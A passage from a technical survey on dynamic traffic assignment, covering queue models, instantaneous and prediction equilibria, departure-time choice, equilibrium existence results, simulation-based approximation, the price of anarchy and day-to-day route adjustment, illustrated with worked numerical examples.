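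*q*′(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − ν if *q*(*t*) > 0,

*q*′(*t*) = max(0, *f*(*t*) − ν) if *q*(*t*) = 0.

A vehicle that arrives at time *t* waits for *q*(*t*)/ν minutes, so it spends

*c*(*t*) = τ + *q*(*t*)/ν

minutes on the link and leaves it at *T*(*t*) = *t* + *c*(*t*). Vehicles leave in the order in which they arrived.

Researchers call Vickrey's queue a point queue because the waiting vehicles take up no road, so it cannot produce spillback. *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) also covers spatial queues, which have limited room. At every step, Seo's simulator calculates how many vehicles could leave the end of each link and how many the next link can accept. The number that move on cannot exceed either figure, so a full link holds back the traffic behind it. Vickrey's queue may understate delays where links are short, but it is simple enough to calculate by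 hand.

### A half-hour rush

Suppose 900 vehicles leave a suburb over 30 minutes, at a steady 30 a minute. Route 1 takes 10 minutes plus any wait in a queue at its start, which releases at most 20 vehicles a minute. Route 2 always takes 15 minutes.

At first everyone takes route 1. The queue grows by 30 − 20 = 10 vehicles a minute, so it contains 10*t* vehicles at minute *t*, and a driver who joins it then waits 10*t*/20 = *t*/2 minutes. At minute 10 the wait reaches 5 minutes, and both routes take 15 minutes.

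If everyone still took route 1 after that, it would become slower than route 2. If fewer than 20 drivers a minute took it, the queue would shrink and route 1 would become faster. So at equilibrium, 20 drivers a minute take route 1 and 10 take route 2. The queue stays at 100 vehicles until departures stop at minute 30, then clears in the next five minutes.

The first 300 drivers travel for 10 to 15 minutes, averaging 12.5, for a total of 3,750 minutes. The other 600 travel for 15 minutes each, for a total of 9,000. The mean is 12,750/900 = 14.17 minutes. A static model would give each route a single travel time for the whole half hour. Since drivers use both routes, the two times would have to be equal, and every trip would take 15 minutes.

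If 20 drivers a minute took route 1 and 10 took route 2 from the start, no queue would ever form. The 30 drivers leaving each minute would spend a total of 20 × 10 + 10 × 15 = 350 minutes travelling, a mean of 11.67 minutes each.

A short queue at the very end lowers the mean a little more, because few drivers arrive afterwards to be delayed by it. One extra driver makes the queue one vehicle longer until it clears, which adds one minute of waiting for every minute the queue still lasts. The marginal cost of route 1 is therefore 10 minutes plus the time until the queue clears, and the marginal cost of route 2 is always 15 minutes. At the optimum, everyone switches to route 1 when the resulting queue will clear in five minutes.

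If drivers switch to route 1 *s* minutes before departures stop, the queue grows to 10*s* vehicles and then takes *s*/2 minutes to clear. It lasts 1.5*s* minutes in total, and setting this to five minutes gives *s* = 3.33. About 33 more drivers take route 1 than in the split without a queue, and each saves five minutes of driving, for a total of 167 minutes. The queue averages about 17 vehicles over the five minutes, which adds 83 minutes of waiting. Total travel time therefore falls from 10,500 to 10,417 minutes, and the mean falls to 11.57 minutes. The equilibrium mean is 1.22 times this.

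The answer would change if the waiting cars took up space. At seven metres each, 100 cars would form a line 700 metres long in a single lane. If the line reached back past the point where the routes divide, it would also delay drivers heading for route 2, and their trips would take longer than 15 minutes.

### Drivers who go by current conditions

In this example, drivers meet the queue as soon as they set off, so the current wait is the wait they will have. If the queue were instead at the far end of route 1, after the ten-minute drive, drivers who foresaw it would choose exactly as before, and the mean trip would still take 14.17 minutes.

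Drivers with a live traffic map may choose routes by current travel times instead. Graf, Harks and Sering define an instantaneous dynamic equilibrium as a flow in which drivers at every junction take a link that lies on a currently fastest route to their destination. The current travel time of a route is the sum of *c*(*t*) over its links at the present moment *t*, even though the driver will reach some of them much later. Drivers can change route along the way in this equilibrium, whereas in the usual dynamic user equilibrium, as Han and colleagues describe it, they keep to the route they chose at the start.

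With the queue at the far end, no queue forms until minute 10. It then grows by 10 vehicles a minute and reaches 100 at minute 20. Before minute 20, the current wait is less than five minutes, so everyone takes route 1. But by minute 20, another 300 vehicles are on their way to the queue, and it grows to 200 by minute 30. A driver who leaves just before minute 20 travels for almost 20 minutes, although route 2 would have taken 15. Everyone who leaves after minute 20 takes route 2. The 600 drivers on route 1 travel for 15 minutes on average, and so do the 300 on route 2, so the overall mean is the same as it would be if route 1 did not exist.

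Instantaneous and experienced-time equilibria can differ whenever a queue changes after a driver chooses a route but before the driver reaches the queue. Graf, Harks and Sering give an example in which this makes some drivers travel in a circle. Drivers can take a direct road to their destination or a detour through a second junction, and both routes take 3 units of time without queues. Some take the detour, and while they are on their way, traffic from elsewhere forms a queue just beyond the second junction. When they reach that junction, continuing would take 4 units at current travel times, the same as going back to the start and taking the direct road, and half of them go back. If drivers had foreseen the queue, more of them would have taken the direct road.

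Graf, Harks and Sering also construct a network with several destinations in which, in every instantaneous equilibrium, vehicles circle forever, even after departures stop. *The Price of Anarchy for Instantaneous Dynamic Equilibria* (2020) points out that the price of anarchy is infinite in this case. If all drivers have the same destination, they all eventually arrive.

The definition of equilibrium also depends on when a route counts as used. In some earlier versions, a route counted as used only while every link on it carried traffic. If vehicles stopped entering before the first of them reached the last link, no route would ever count as used. Boyce, Ran and LeBlanc admitted, in a passage quoted by Graf, Harks and Sering, that under their own definition "for some networks every flow can be in equilibrium". Defining equilibrium by a condition on each link that vehicles enter avoids this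 problem.

Simulators often use current travel times because dynamic user equilibrium is much harder to compute. Seo's simulator does this and calls the result "dynamic user optimum", a name that is easy to confuse with both user equilibrium and system optimum. Whether drivers seem to be at equilibrium can depend on whether the relative gap is calculated from current or experienced travel times. In the example with the queue at the far end, the gap is zero with current times, because every driver took the route that was fastest at departure. With experienced times it is 8.3 per cent. Route 2 would have saved the 300 drivers who left between minutes 10 and 20 an average of 2.5 minutes each. Route 1 would have saved the 150 who left after minute 25 the same average amount, because the queue was clearing by the time they would have reached it. These savings total 1,125 of the 13,500 minutes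 that all drivers spent travelling.

### Drivers who go by forecasts

A navigation service can also forecast how queues will change. *Machine-Learned Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (Graf, Harks and colleagues, 2021) gives each group of drivers a rule that predicts the length of every queue at every future time. At each junction, drivers take a route that is fastest according to the latest prediction. *Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Network Flows* (Graf, Harks and colleagues, 2023) calls the result a prediction equilibrium if no driver can improve their predicted travel time at any point by switching routes. A rule that predicts no change in any queue leads to the instantaneous equilibrium, and a perfect forecast leads to the equilibrium in experienced times.

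Other rules lead to other equilibria. One of the simplest assumes that a queue will continue to grow or shrink at its present rate, so that its predicted length *s* minutes from now is

max(0, *q*(*t*) + *s* *q*′(*t*)).

Suppose that all drivers in the half-hour rush use this rule, with the queue again at the far end of route 1. Until minute 10 there is no queue, so everyone takes route 1. Just after minute 10, the queue is growing by 10 vehicles a minute. The rule predicts a queue of more than 100 vehicles in ten minutes, so everyone takes route 2. At minute 20 the last of the early drivers reach the queue, which starts to shrink by 20 vehicles a minute. The rule now predicts no queue, so everyone goes back to route 1 for the last ten minutes. The 600 drivers on route 1 travel for 12.5 minutes on average and the 300 on route 2 for 15, so the overall mean is 13.33 minutes.

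The table compares this result with the others for the same 900 drivers. The relative gap uses experienced travel times.

| How drivers choose | Mean minutes | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 14.17 | 0% |
| Current queue | 15.00 | 8.3% |
| Present trend continues | 13.33 | 9.4% |
| System optimum | 11.57 | 12.8% |

The trend forecast is often wrong. A driver who leaves at minute 15 takes route 2 to avoid a predicted queue of 150 vehicles, but the queue would have cleared before the driver reached it. Mean travel time is still shorter than with perfect forecasts, because drivers who mistakenly take route 2 allow the queue to clear for those who leave later. Better forecasts can help an individual driver but lengthen the average trip if everyone has them.

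The forecasts can also come from a model learned from past traffic. Such a model affects the traffic it predicts, since drivers who avoid a predicted queue may prevent it from forming. Prediction equilibrium takes this into account by basing the forecasts on the queues that drivers create when they follow those forecasts. It requires only that drivers act on the forecasts, which need not be accurate. Graf and colleagues proved in 2021 that such an equilibrium exists if the forecasts depend only on past queues, vary continuously with them and never imply that vehicles overtake one another on a link.

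In the same work, they tested a simple learned model, a linear regression that predicts a link's queue from ten past observations of that queue and those of neighbouring links. They trained it on simulations in which all drivers relied on current queues, then compared it with four fixed rules: no queues, no change in the present queues, a continuing trend, and a trend averaged over a recent period.

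On a small artificial network with five links, an equal number of drivers used each of the five methods. Those who used the learned model had the shortest trips, followed by those who ignored queues. On the Sioux Falls and central Tokyo networks, the learned model did no better than simple rules. In Sioux Falls, its drivers did about as well as those who used the averaged trend and slightly worse than those who assumed no change. In Tokyo, they did about as well as those who assumed no change or a continuing trend.

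Poor forecasts do not seem to explain the lack of improvement. The model accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in queue lengths in its Tokyo test data, and for more than 90 per cent on all but six links in Sioux Falls. But a forecast helps a driver only if it leads them to a different route that is faster, so accurate forecasts of most queues may add little to what drivers can learn from current conditions. In the tests on the two city networks, very few drivers used each method and all others went by current queues, as in the training data, so the tests don't show what would happen if most drivers followed the learned model.

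*Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (Graf, Harks and Markl, 2024) allows random errors in the forecasts, so drivers at the same junction may see different routes as fastest. This extends the idea behind stochastic user equilibrium to changing traffic. The model also avoids the logit formula's problem with overlapping routes, because the errors apply to the traffic measurements that all the routes share.

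### Choosing when to leave

Many commuters can also avoid a queue by leaving earlier or later. They then weigh time on the road against the inconvenience of arriving at the wrong time. In *An Infinite-Dimensional Variational Inequality Formulation and Existence Result for Dynamic User Equilibrium* (2013), the cost of leaving at time *t* on route *r* is

*c*(*r*, *t*) + *F*(*t* + *c*(*r*, *t*) − *A*),

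where *A* is the desired arrival time and *F* is a penalty for arriving before or after it. At equilibrium, every combination of route and departure time that drivers choose has the same cost, and no other combination costs less. This is the form of equilibrium that Friesz and colleagues introduced in 1993.

Vickrey's bottleneck model is the standard simple case. Suppose 900 commuters all want to arrive at 9:00 and must pass a single bottleneck that lets 20 vehicles through per minute. Getting them all through takes 45 minutes, so they can't all be on time. Suppose each minute early is half as bad as a minute waiting in the queue, and each minute late is twice as bad as a minute in the queue. The rest of the drive takes everyone equally long, so we can ignore it.

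The first and last commuters do not wait. If the first arrives *E* minutes early and the last *L* minutes late, their costs are 0.5*E* and 2*L*. The costs must be equal, and *E* + *L* = 45, so *E* = 36 and *L* = 9. The rush therefore lasts from 8:24 to 9:09, and every commuter's cost equals 18 minutes of waiting.

This also fixes the departure rates. Suppose two commuters both arrive early, one a minute after the other. The second is a minute less early, which is worth half a minute of waiting, so their costs are equal only if the second waits half a minute longer. The second must therefore set off half a minute after the first. Since 20 vehicles a minute pass the bottleneck, commuters who will arrive early must set off at a rate of 40 a minute. If both commuters arrive late, the second must wait two minutes less than the first and so sets off three minutes after it, which gives a rate of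 only 6.7 vehicles a minute.

| Leaves | Waits (minutes) | Arrives | Early or late | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:24 | 0 | 8:24 | 36 minutes early | 18 |
| 8:33 | 9 | 8:42 | 18 minutes early | 18 |
| 8:42 | 18 | 9:00 | on time | 18 |
| 8:51 | 12 | 9:03 | 3 minutes late | 18 |
| 9:09 | 0 | 9:09 | 9 minutes late | 18 |

At equilibrium, no commuter can lower their cost by leaving at another time, but commuters who adjust their departure times from day to day may not settle into this pattern.

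At the system optimum, 20 commuters a minute leave from 8:24 to 9:09. They arrive at the same times as at equilibrium but never queue, and the mean cost falls from 18 to 9, so the price of anarchy is 2. The commuter who arrives at exactly 9:00 now has no cost, while the first still has a cost of 18. Many commuters would therefore gain by leaving closer to 9:00, which would bring the queue back.

When people choose their departure times, a researcher testing whether learning commuters have reached equilibrium must compare total costs rather than travel times. In this example, commuters wait between 0 and 18 minutes at equilibrium, although they all travel along the same road. Total costs depend on how much each person minds being early or late. The researcher sets these penalties in a simulation but has to estimate them for real commuters, and an error in the estimates could look like a failure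 to reach equilibrium.

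## Can a dynamic equilibrium be found, and is there only one?

Researchers can use an equilibrium as a benchmark only if it exists and they can calculate it. It also helps if there is only one, because otherwise learners who miss the calculated equilibrium may have reached another. Static user equilibrium exists, can be calculated by minimizing Beckmann's *B*, and has unique link travel times. Mathematicians have proved similar results for dynamic user equilibrium, but mostly for a single origin and destination and for queues that take up no road space. For whole cities, planners approximate an equilibrium by running a simulation many times.

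### Building an equilibrium phase by phase

Koch and Skutella, in *Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy for Flows Over Time*, study a network of Vickrey queues in which drivers leave one origin for one destination at a constant rate. Drivers are infinitely small, as in Wardrop's model, and choose routes by the travel times they experience. Koch and Skutella call the dynamic user equilibrium of this model a Nash flow over time. They prove that it is also the state in which no driver overtakes another. If a later driver arrived first, the earlier one could have arrived even sooner by taking the later driver's route.

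Because nobody overtakes, drivers are affected only by those who left before them, so the equilibrium can be built in order of departure. Suppose that drivers who leave the origin one minute apart reach the start of a link *d*₁ minutes apart and its end *d*₂ minutes apart. If *y* drivers per minute of departure take the link and its capacity is ν, then

*d*₂ = *y*/ν if the link has a queue,

*d*₂ = max(*d*₁, *y*/ν) if it has none.

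A queue releases ν vehicles a minute, so *y* drivers need *y*/ν minutes to get through. All used links that lead into the same junction must give the same *d*₂, and this condition determines how drivers divide. The split stays the same until another route becomes equally fast or a queue disappears, and then a new phase begins with a new split.

The half-hour rush has two phases. At first, all 30 drivers a minute take route 1, where the queue releases 20 a minute. So *d*₂ = 30/20 = 1.5, and the trip gets half a minute longer for each minute later that a driver leaves. At minute 10, route 2 becomes equally fast. It has no queue, so its *d*₂ is 1. Route 1 has the same *d*₂ only if 20 drivers a minute take it, so the other 10 take route 2.

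If route 2 could take only 5 vehicles a minute, it would soon have a queue too. The split would then have to satisfy *y*₁/20 = *y*₂/5, which gives 24 drivers a minute on route 1 and 6 on route 2. This would make *d*₂ 1.2, and trips would keep getting longer, by 12 seconds for each minute later that a driver leaves.

### Existence, uniqueness and stability

Cominetti, Correa and Larré (2014), in *Dynamic Equilibria in Fluid Queueing Networks*, proved that the equations for each phase always have a solution, so this construction yields an equilibrium. The result allows the departure rate to change over time, provided it changes in steps. They also proved that travel times are unique, but only among equilibria in which arrival times have a definite rate of change just after every moment.

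This restriction left open whether two different equilibria could develop from the same initial state, each starting with infinitely many phases that get shorter toward the start. Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch (2021), in *Continuity, Uniqueness and Long-Term Behavior of Nash Flows Over Time*, ruled this out for constant departure rates. However, only the travel times are unique. If two identical roads each have room for all the traffic, drivers can divide between them in any way, and the division can change from minute to minute.

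They also proved that the equilibrium is continuous, so small errors in the model's inputs cause only small errors in arrival times. The new equilibrium stays close to the old one forever after a small change in the links' empty travel times. If capacities or the departure rate change slightly, it stays close over any fixed period but may slowly drift away in the long run.

Their proof depends on what happens if drivers keep leaving at the same rate indefinitely. A network's capacity is the smallest total capacity of any set of links that every route must cross. *Long term behavior of dynamic equilibria in fluid queuing networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Olver, 2021) showed that if the departure rate does not exceed this capacity, all queues stop changing after a finite time. This is not obvious, because traffic from several queues can reach the narrowest point together and temporarily exceed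 its capacity many times over. Olver and colleagues extended the result to higher departure rates, at which each queue eventually either stays constant or grows at a constant rate.

Even when traffic reaches its final state in finite time, that time can be very long. In *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time*, Dahlmeier, Paschmanns and colleagues (2026) prove that the final travel time can jump when a capacity crosses a threshold, and that the time needed to reach the final state grows without limit near such a jump. For example, suppose 30 drivers a minute leave indefinitely in the two-route network. If route 1 can take 30 vehicles a minute, every trip takes 10 minutes. If it can take only 29.9, the queue grows by one vehicle every ten minutes, and trips eventually take 15 minutes, but only after about 25 hours. After two hours the wait is just 24 seconds, so a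 rush-hour simulation would show almost nothing of the final state.

These results assume infinitely small vehicles, but simulated vehicles have a definite size. *Convergence of Approximate and Packet Routing Equilibria to Nash Flows Over Time* (Olver, Sering and Vargas Koch, 2024) proves that, in one model with indivisible vehicles, the equilibria approach the Nash flow over time as each vehicle's share of the traffic shrinks to zero. It proves the same for approximate equilibria, in which no driver arrives more than a small tolerance after the earliest possible time, as that tolerance shrinks to zero. Both results are for one origin and one destination.

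A researcher cannot tell from a limit theorem how small the tolerance must be on a given network. There is reason for caution, because Cheng and Jiang show for the static model that if link cost functions can have any non-decreasing shape, then for every fixed tolerance some networks have an approximate equilibrium with only a tiny fraction of the exact equilibrium's total travel time.

### Several destinations and spillback

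With several origins and destinations, a driver who leaves later may join a queue ahead of one who left earlier from farther away, so the equilibrium can no longer be built in order of departure. According to *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch, 2025), equilibria still exist, but they need not be unique, and mathematicians understand their structure only in special cases.

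With spillback, Israel and Sering (2020) explain in *The Impact of Spillback on the Price of Anarchy*, a phase can also end because a link fills up or because the outflow of a full link changes. Drivers still leave each link in the order they entered, but Rosner and colleagues report that equilibria may not be unique and may not settle into a final state. Constant tolls can cause both problems even without spillback and with a single destination.

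Random errors can make the equilibrium unique again. In the stochastic prediction equilibrium of Graf and colleagues, drivers act on noisy forecasts, and exactly one equilibrium exists, even with several destinations, if the distribution of the errors is sufficiently regular. But this is a different benchmark, and its result depends on the assumed errors and forecasts.

City simulations usually have many destinations, and many include spillback, so a difference between learning agents' routes and a calculated dynamic user equilibrium doesn't by itself show that the agents are out of equilibrium. The agents' relative gap is better evidence, because it compares each agent's trip with the alternatives under the traffic the agents created.

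### Approximating an equilibrium by repeated simulation

The usual calculation alternates between network loading and route choice. The computer simulates the whole period, finds the route that would have been fastest for each departure time, moves some drivers to it, and simulates the period again. If it moved everyone at once, traffic could swing back and forth between routes. The method of successive averages avoids this by moving half of the drivers before the second run, a third before the third, and 1/*n* before run *n*.

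To measure progress, researchers extend the relative gap to departure times. Let *h* be the number of drivers who leave on a route during a short interval, *c* their experienced travel time, and *m* the shortest time then available between the same two points. The gap is

Σ *h*(*c* − *m*) / Σ *hc*,

where both sums cover all routes and departure intervals. As in the static case, many researchers instead divide by the total of the shortest times, Σ *hm*.

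In the half-hour rush, the method of successive averages happens to reach the exact equilibrium in three runs. The first run sends everyone along route 1, which is faster when the roads are empty.

| Run | Drivers per minute on route 1 after minute 10 | Mean minutes, all drivers | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 17.50 | 19.0% |
| 2 | 15 | 13.33 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 14.17 | 0% |

After the first run, route 2 is faster for everyone who left after minute 10, so half of these drivers move to it. This shortens the queue on route 1 so much that route 1 is faster in the second run, and a third of the drivers on route 2 return. In the third run, the two routes take equally long after minute 10. If the computer breaks this tie in favour of route 1, a quarter of the drivers on route 2 move before the fourth run, and the gap rises to 4.2 per cent.

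In the static model, such calculations have a fixed function to minimise, *B*. Dynamic models with realistic queues generally have no counterpart to *B*, so there is no guarantee that the gap will keep falling.

The traffic simulators SUMO and MATSim use variants of the same idea. SUMO's iterative assignment gives each vehicle a list of routes, each with a probability. After every run, it adds any fast new routes it finds to the lists and shifts probability towards the routes that took less time. In MATSim, each simulated person has a small set of plans for the day. After each run, the program scores the plan the person followed, counting late arrival as well as travel time. A minority of people then receive a new route or departure time, and the others choose among their existing plans, favouring those with high scores. Users commonly switch off the creation of new plans for the last runs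 so that the scores settle.

### What a small gap leaves open

The method used to find an equilibrium can itself make traffic stable. By run 100, the method of successive averages moves only 1 per cent of drivers, so the flows barely change whether or not faster routes are available. Traffic in MATSim also becomes steadier once people stop receiving new plans. Researchers should therefore report the gap as well as whether the flows have settled.

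The gap also depends on which routes are on the program's list. If the list for the half-hour rush contained only route 1, everyone would take that route and the gap would be zero, but the same traffic measured against both routes has a gap of 19 per cent.

Many simulators include random variation, which can produce a gap even at equilibrium. Suppose drivers split evenly between two routes that both average 15 minutes over many runs, but whose times vary independently from run to run, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one minute. The faster route in each run takes about 14.4 minutes on average, so the measured gap is nearly 4 per cent, even though no driver could have known in advance which route would be faster. Averaging travel times over many runs before comparing routes removes most of this error.

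Averaging over departure times can also create a gap. At the equilibrium of the half-hour rush, route 1 is faster than route 2 only for the first ten minutes. A program that averages each route's travel time over the whole half hour gets 14.17 minutes for route 1 and 15 for route 2, and reports a gap of 1.3 per cent although no driver could have saved time.

Even an accurate gap of zero describes only the traffic in that calculation. If several equilibria exist, calculations that start from different routes or use different random numbers may reach different ones, all with a small gap. A researcher can check for this by repeating the calculation from several starting points and comparing total travel times. If the totals are very different, a single baseline is not enough, though similar totals don't prove that the equilibrium is unique.

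Seo's simulator, UNsim, needs no repeated runs, because its drivers choose routes using current travel times. It is also differentiable, so it can calculate how a result such as total travel time would respond to a small change in any input. Route choice usually prevents this, because a driver takes either one road or another. UNsim tracks how many vehicles on each link are heading for each destination, and the shares that turn onto each road change smoothly with these numbers. Calculating all the responses takes about two to five times as long as a simulation, however many inputs there are.

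In a test on a Chicago network with about 2,500 links and a million vehicles over three hours, Seo adjusted 15,000 toll values at once and found a good solution in about 40 minutes. That speed makes UNsim attractive for studies that need many simulations, but its output is a suitable baseline only for learners with a live traffic map, not for those who minimise the travel times they experience.

### The dynamic system optimum

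When departure times are fixed, the dynamic system optimum is the choice of routes that minimises the total travel time of all drivers, including time in queues. Mathematicians often study a related problem, the quickest flow, which brings a given number of vehicles to their destination as early as possible. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson found a way to calculate it for one origin and destination. For a deadline *D*, find the constant flow *f* that maximises

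*D*|*f*| − Σ τ*f*,

where |*f*| is the number of vehicles that set off per minute, and the sum covers all links, each with its empty travel time τ and its own flow. No link may exceed its capacity, and |*f*| may not exceed the departure rate. The result is the largest number of vehicles that can arrive by the deadline. The earliest deadline by which all of them can arrive is the answer.

In the half-hour rush, the best flow is 20 vehicles a minute on route 1 and 10 on route 2. This flow can deliver 30*D* − 20 × 10 − 10 × 15 = 30*D* − 350 vehicles by minute *D*, which reaches 900 at minute 41.67. David Gale showed that a single traffic pattern can maximise the number of arrivals by every moment. Such a pattern also has the lowest mean arrival time and, since departure times are fixed, the lowest mean travel time. Here it is the optimum from the earlier example, with a mean travel time of 11.57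 minutes.

The price of anarchy nevertheless depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Equilibrium | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean travel time (minutes) | 14.17 | 11.57 | 1.22 |
| Mean arrival time (minutes after the start) | 29.17 | 26.57 | 1.10 |
| Last arrival (minutes after the start) | 45 | 41.67 | 1.08 |
| Vehicles arrived by minute 25 | 300 | 400 | 1.33 |

Olver and colleagues (2024) note that the ratio of mean travel time at equilibrium to the lowest achievable mean has no general limit. Suppose route 1 takes one minute and has room for 29 of the 30 drivers who leave each minute, while route 2 takes 15 minutes. If the rush lasts long enough, the queue on route 1 grows until every trip takes 15 minutes. Sending one driver a minute along route 2 from the start would keep the mean below 1.5 minutes, so the ratio exceeds 10. Koch and Skutella prove that the ratio for arrivals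 by a given time has no general limit either, but that every equilibrium is optimal if all routes take equally long when empty.

The ratios are smaller for completion time, the moment of the last arrival. Correa, Cristi and Oosterwijk (2019), in *On the Price of Anarchy for flows over time*, prove that the equilibrium takes at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times as long as the quickest flow. They assume that there is one origin and one destination, that drivers leave at a constant rate, that queues follow Vickrey's rule, and that the quickest flow uses the same departure rate as the equilibrium. On parallel links, the limit is 4/3 even without the last assumption.

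They show how time is lost with an example that, scaled to 600 vehicles leaving *s* over 20 minutes, has two routes, *s*–*u*–*t* and *s*–*v*–*t*. Each route takes 10 minutes when empty. The links from *s* to *u* and from *v* to *t* take no time when empty but release only 15 vehicles a minute. If half the drivers take each route, nobody waits and the last vehicle arrives at minute 30. Adding a shortcut from *u* to *v* that takes no time creates a third route, *s*–*u*–*v*–*t*, which uses both of the limited links. At equilibrium, everyone takes this route at first, and half the drivers still do after minute 10. The last vehicle then arrives at minute 40 instead of 30, a ratio of 4/3. The mean trip takes 10 minutes with or without the shortcut, because early drivers gain as much from it as later ones lose.

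The condition on departure rates matters because the quickest flow may hold drivers back at the start. Correa and colleagues could have dropped the condition if letting drivers leave faster never delayed the last arrival at equilibrium. They conjectured that it never does, but Correa disproved this for general networks in October 2026, according to Dahlmeier and colleagues. The counterexample rules out this argument for the general limit of 1.58, but does not by itself show that the ratio can exceed 1.58.

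The conjecture remains open for networks made only by joining links end to end or side by side. In *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity*, Chen, Deng and Wang (2026) proved it for networks in which drivers choose between links only at the origin, and for chains of such networks. They also proved that these are the only networks on which closing a link can never reduce the longest travel time at equilibrium.

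With spillback, even the ratio of equilibrium to optimal completion time has no limit that holds for all networks. Israel and Sering describe a road that divides into a short link and a longer one. The short link fills up, and its queue extends back onto the shared road, where drivers for both links would have to wait. The longer link therefore never becomes faster, and nobody uses it. On any one network, though, the ratio stays below some constant regardless of how many vehicles travel.

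Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026) prove in *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* that time-varying tolls can turn many dynamic flows into equilibria. Without tolls or other incentives, no general theorem limits how far mean travel time at a dynamic equilibrium can exceed the optimum. To find how much travel time a learned router could save, researchers must therefore calculate both the equilibrium and optimal mean travel times for their own network.

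### Reporting a baseline that others can check

Studies of learned route choice often compare their agents with a "dynamic user equilibrium" from a simulator. Readers can check this baseline only if the study specifies the loading model, including whether queues take up road space, how junctions share capacity, and how many real vehicles each simulated one represents. The study should also list the available routes, or explain how the program generated them, and confirm that the baseline and the learning agents had the same routes available.

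The study should explain whether drivers chose by current, forecast or experienced travel times, and whether they could change route on the way. If departure times were fixed, it should publish them. If drivers chose them, it should give the penalties for arriving early and late, and the equilibrium gap should include these penalties as well as travel time.

To interpret the gap, readers need the formula, the length of the departure intervals, and the number of runs over which the program averaged travel times. They also need the total travel time the program reaches from each of several starting points. If a baseline has a gap of 3 per cent and its total travel time varies by 2 per cent between starting points, a router that beats it by 1 per cent may only have been compared with a run whose starting point led to a high total travel time.

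## Does day-to-day adjustment lead to equilibrium?

A program that searches for an equilibrium can move drivers in any way that reduces the relative gap, but commuters and learning agents only revise their own routes from one day to the next. Transport researchers call this day-to-day adjustment. Whether it leads to user equilibrium depends largely on how strongly drivers react to each day's travel times.

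### Switching to faster routes

In 1984 Michael Smith proposed a rule in which drivers switch to a faster route at a rate proportional to the time they would save. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, list it among several switching rules that lead to user equilibrium under suitable conditions. If *h*(*r*) drivers use route *r*, and route *q* between the same points is faster, drivers move from *r* to *q* at the rate

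*k* *h*(*r*) (*c*(*r*) − *c*(*q*)),

where *k* describes how quickly they react. Nobody moves to a slower route.

Beckmann's *B*, the function that is smallest at user equilibrium, always falls under this rule. Each driver who moves from *r* to *q* changes *B* by *c*(*q*) − *c*(*r*), so *B* changes at the rate

−*k* Σ *h*(*r*) (*c*(*r*) − *c*(*q*))²,

where the sum covers all pairs in which *r* is slower than *q*. This is negative as long as anyone uses a route that is slower than another. It is zero only at user equilibrium, so traffic must approach that state.

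Drivers can also adjust by copying each other. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Krichene, Drighès and Bayen, 2014) analyses the replicator dynamics, in which drivers meet in random pairs and compare travel times. The driver whose trip took longer adopts the other's route with a probability proportional to the difference. *B* then falls at a rate proportional to the variance of travel times among drivers with the same origin and destination. But drivers who only copy others never try a route that nobody uses. Unless every route has some drivers at the start, traffic can therefore get stuck with all used routes taking equally long and an unused one being faster.

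### A few days on two roads

Both arguments assume that drivers switch routes continuously, a few at a time, so that travel times change as they switch. But commuters usually switch between one day and the next, before they know what the others will do.

Suppose 700 of the 1,000 drivers in the two-road example take the narrow road on the first day, which makes it four minutes slower than the wide road. Cautious drivers follow a daily version of Smith's rule in which 5 per cent of those on the slower road switch for each minute they would have saved, so 20 per cent of the 700, or 140 drivers, switch. Abrupt drivers follow the same rule with 15 per cent per minute.

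| Day | Cautious: drivers on the narrow road | Cautious: mean minutes | Abrupt: drivers on the narrow road | Abrupt: mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 22.8 | 700 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 560 | 20.7 | 280 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 526 | 20.3 | 755 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 513 | 20.1 | 177 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 506 | 20.1 | 974 | 29.2 |
| 6 | 503 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 7 | 501 | 20.0 | 1,000 | 30.0 |

The cautious drivers approach the equilibrium of 500. The abrupt drivers overshoot it by more each time, and from day 6 they all change roads together every day. Their mean trip then takes 25 minutes, five minutes longer than at equilibrium. *B* falls from 17,900 to 17,536 after the first day if drivers are cautious, but rises to 17,984 if they are abrupt.

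Whether traffic settles also depends on the starting point. If 600 abrupt drivers take the narrow road on the first day, 420, 559 and 460 take it on the next three days, and traffic settles. It does so from any start between about 333 and 667. A researcher who starts a simulation close to equilibrium could therefore miss an instability that a road closure or a holiday would set off. At 20 per cent per minute or more, even a tiny disturbance grows.

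### Remembering earlier days

Joel Horowitz studied drivers who also take earlier days into account. In a simple version of his 1984 model, each driver keeps an estimate *C*(*r*) of every route's travel time and updates it after each day to

(1 − *w*) *C*(*r*) + *w* *c*(*r*),

where *w* is the weight on the latest day. Drivers then choose by the logit formula, with estimates in place of actual times. If the estimates stop changing, they must equal the actual times, so the resting point is a stochastic user equilibrium. Sun and Li describe the process as converging to such an equilibrium.

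Traffic doesn't always converge to equilibrium, though. Suppose the 1,000 drivers in the two-road example have a sensitivity θ of 1 per minute. Near equilibrium, if the narrow road's estimate rises by one minute relative to the wide road's, about 250 drivers leave the narrow road, which makes it five minutes faster. Each day multiplies the estimated difference by about 1 − 6*w*, so traffic settles only if *w* is below one third. With *w* = 0.5, the number on the narrow road eventually alternates between about 47 and 953.

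Sun and Li also describe a 2024 model by Li and colleagues in which drivers add up past travel times instead of averaging them. This leads to exact user equilibrium. If one road is always half a minute slower, the average difference stays at half a minute, and a constant share of drivers keeps using the slower road. The total difference grows by half a minute a day, so drivers who add up their times eventually almost all avoid that road. Traffic in this model can therefore settle with both roads in use only if they take equally long.

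The learning algorithm Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, works in the same way. After each day, it multiplies the probability of choosing route *r* by

e^(−η*c*(*r*))

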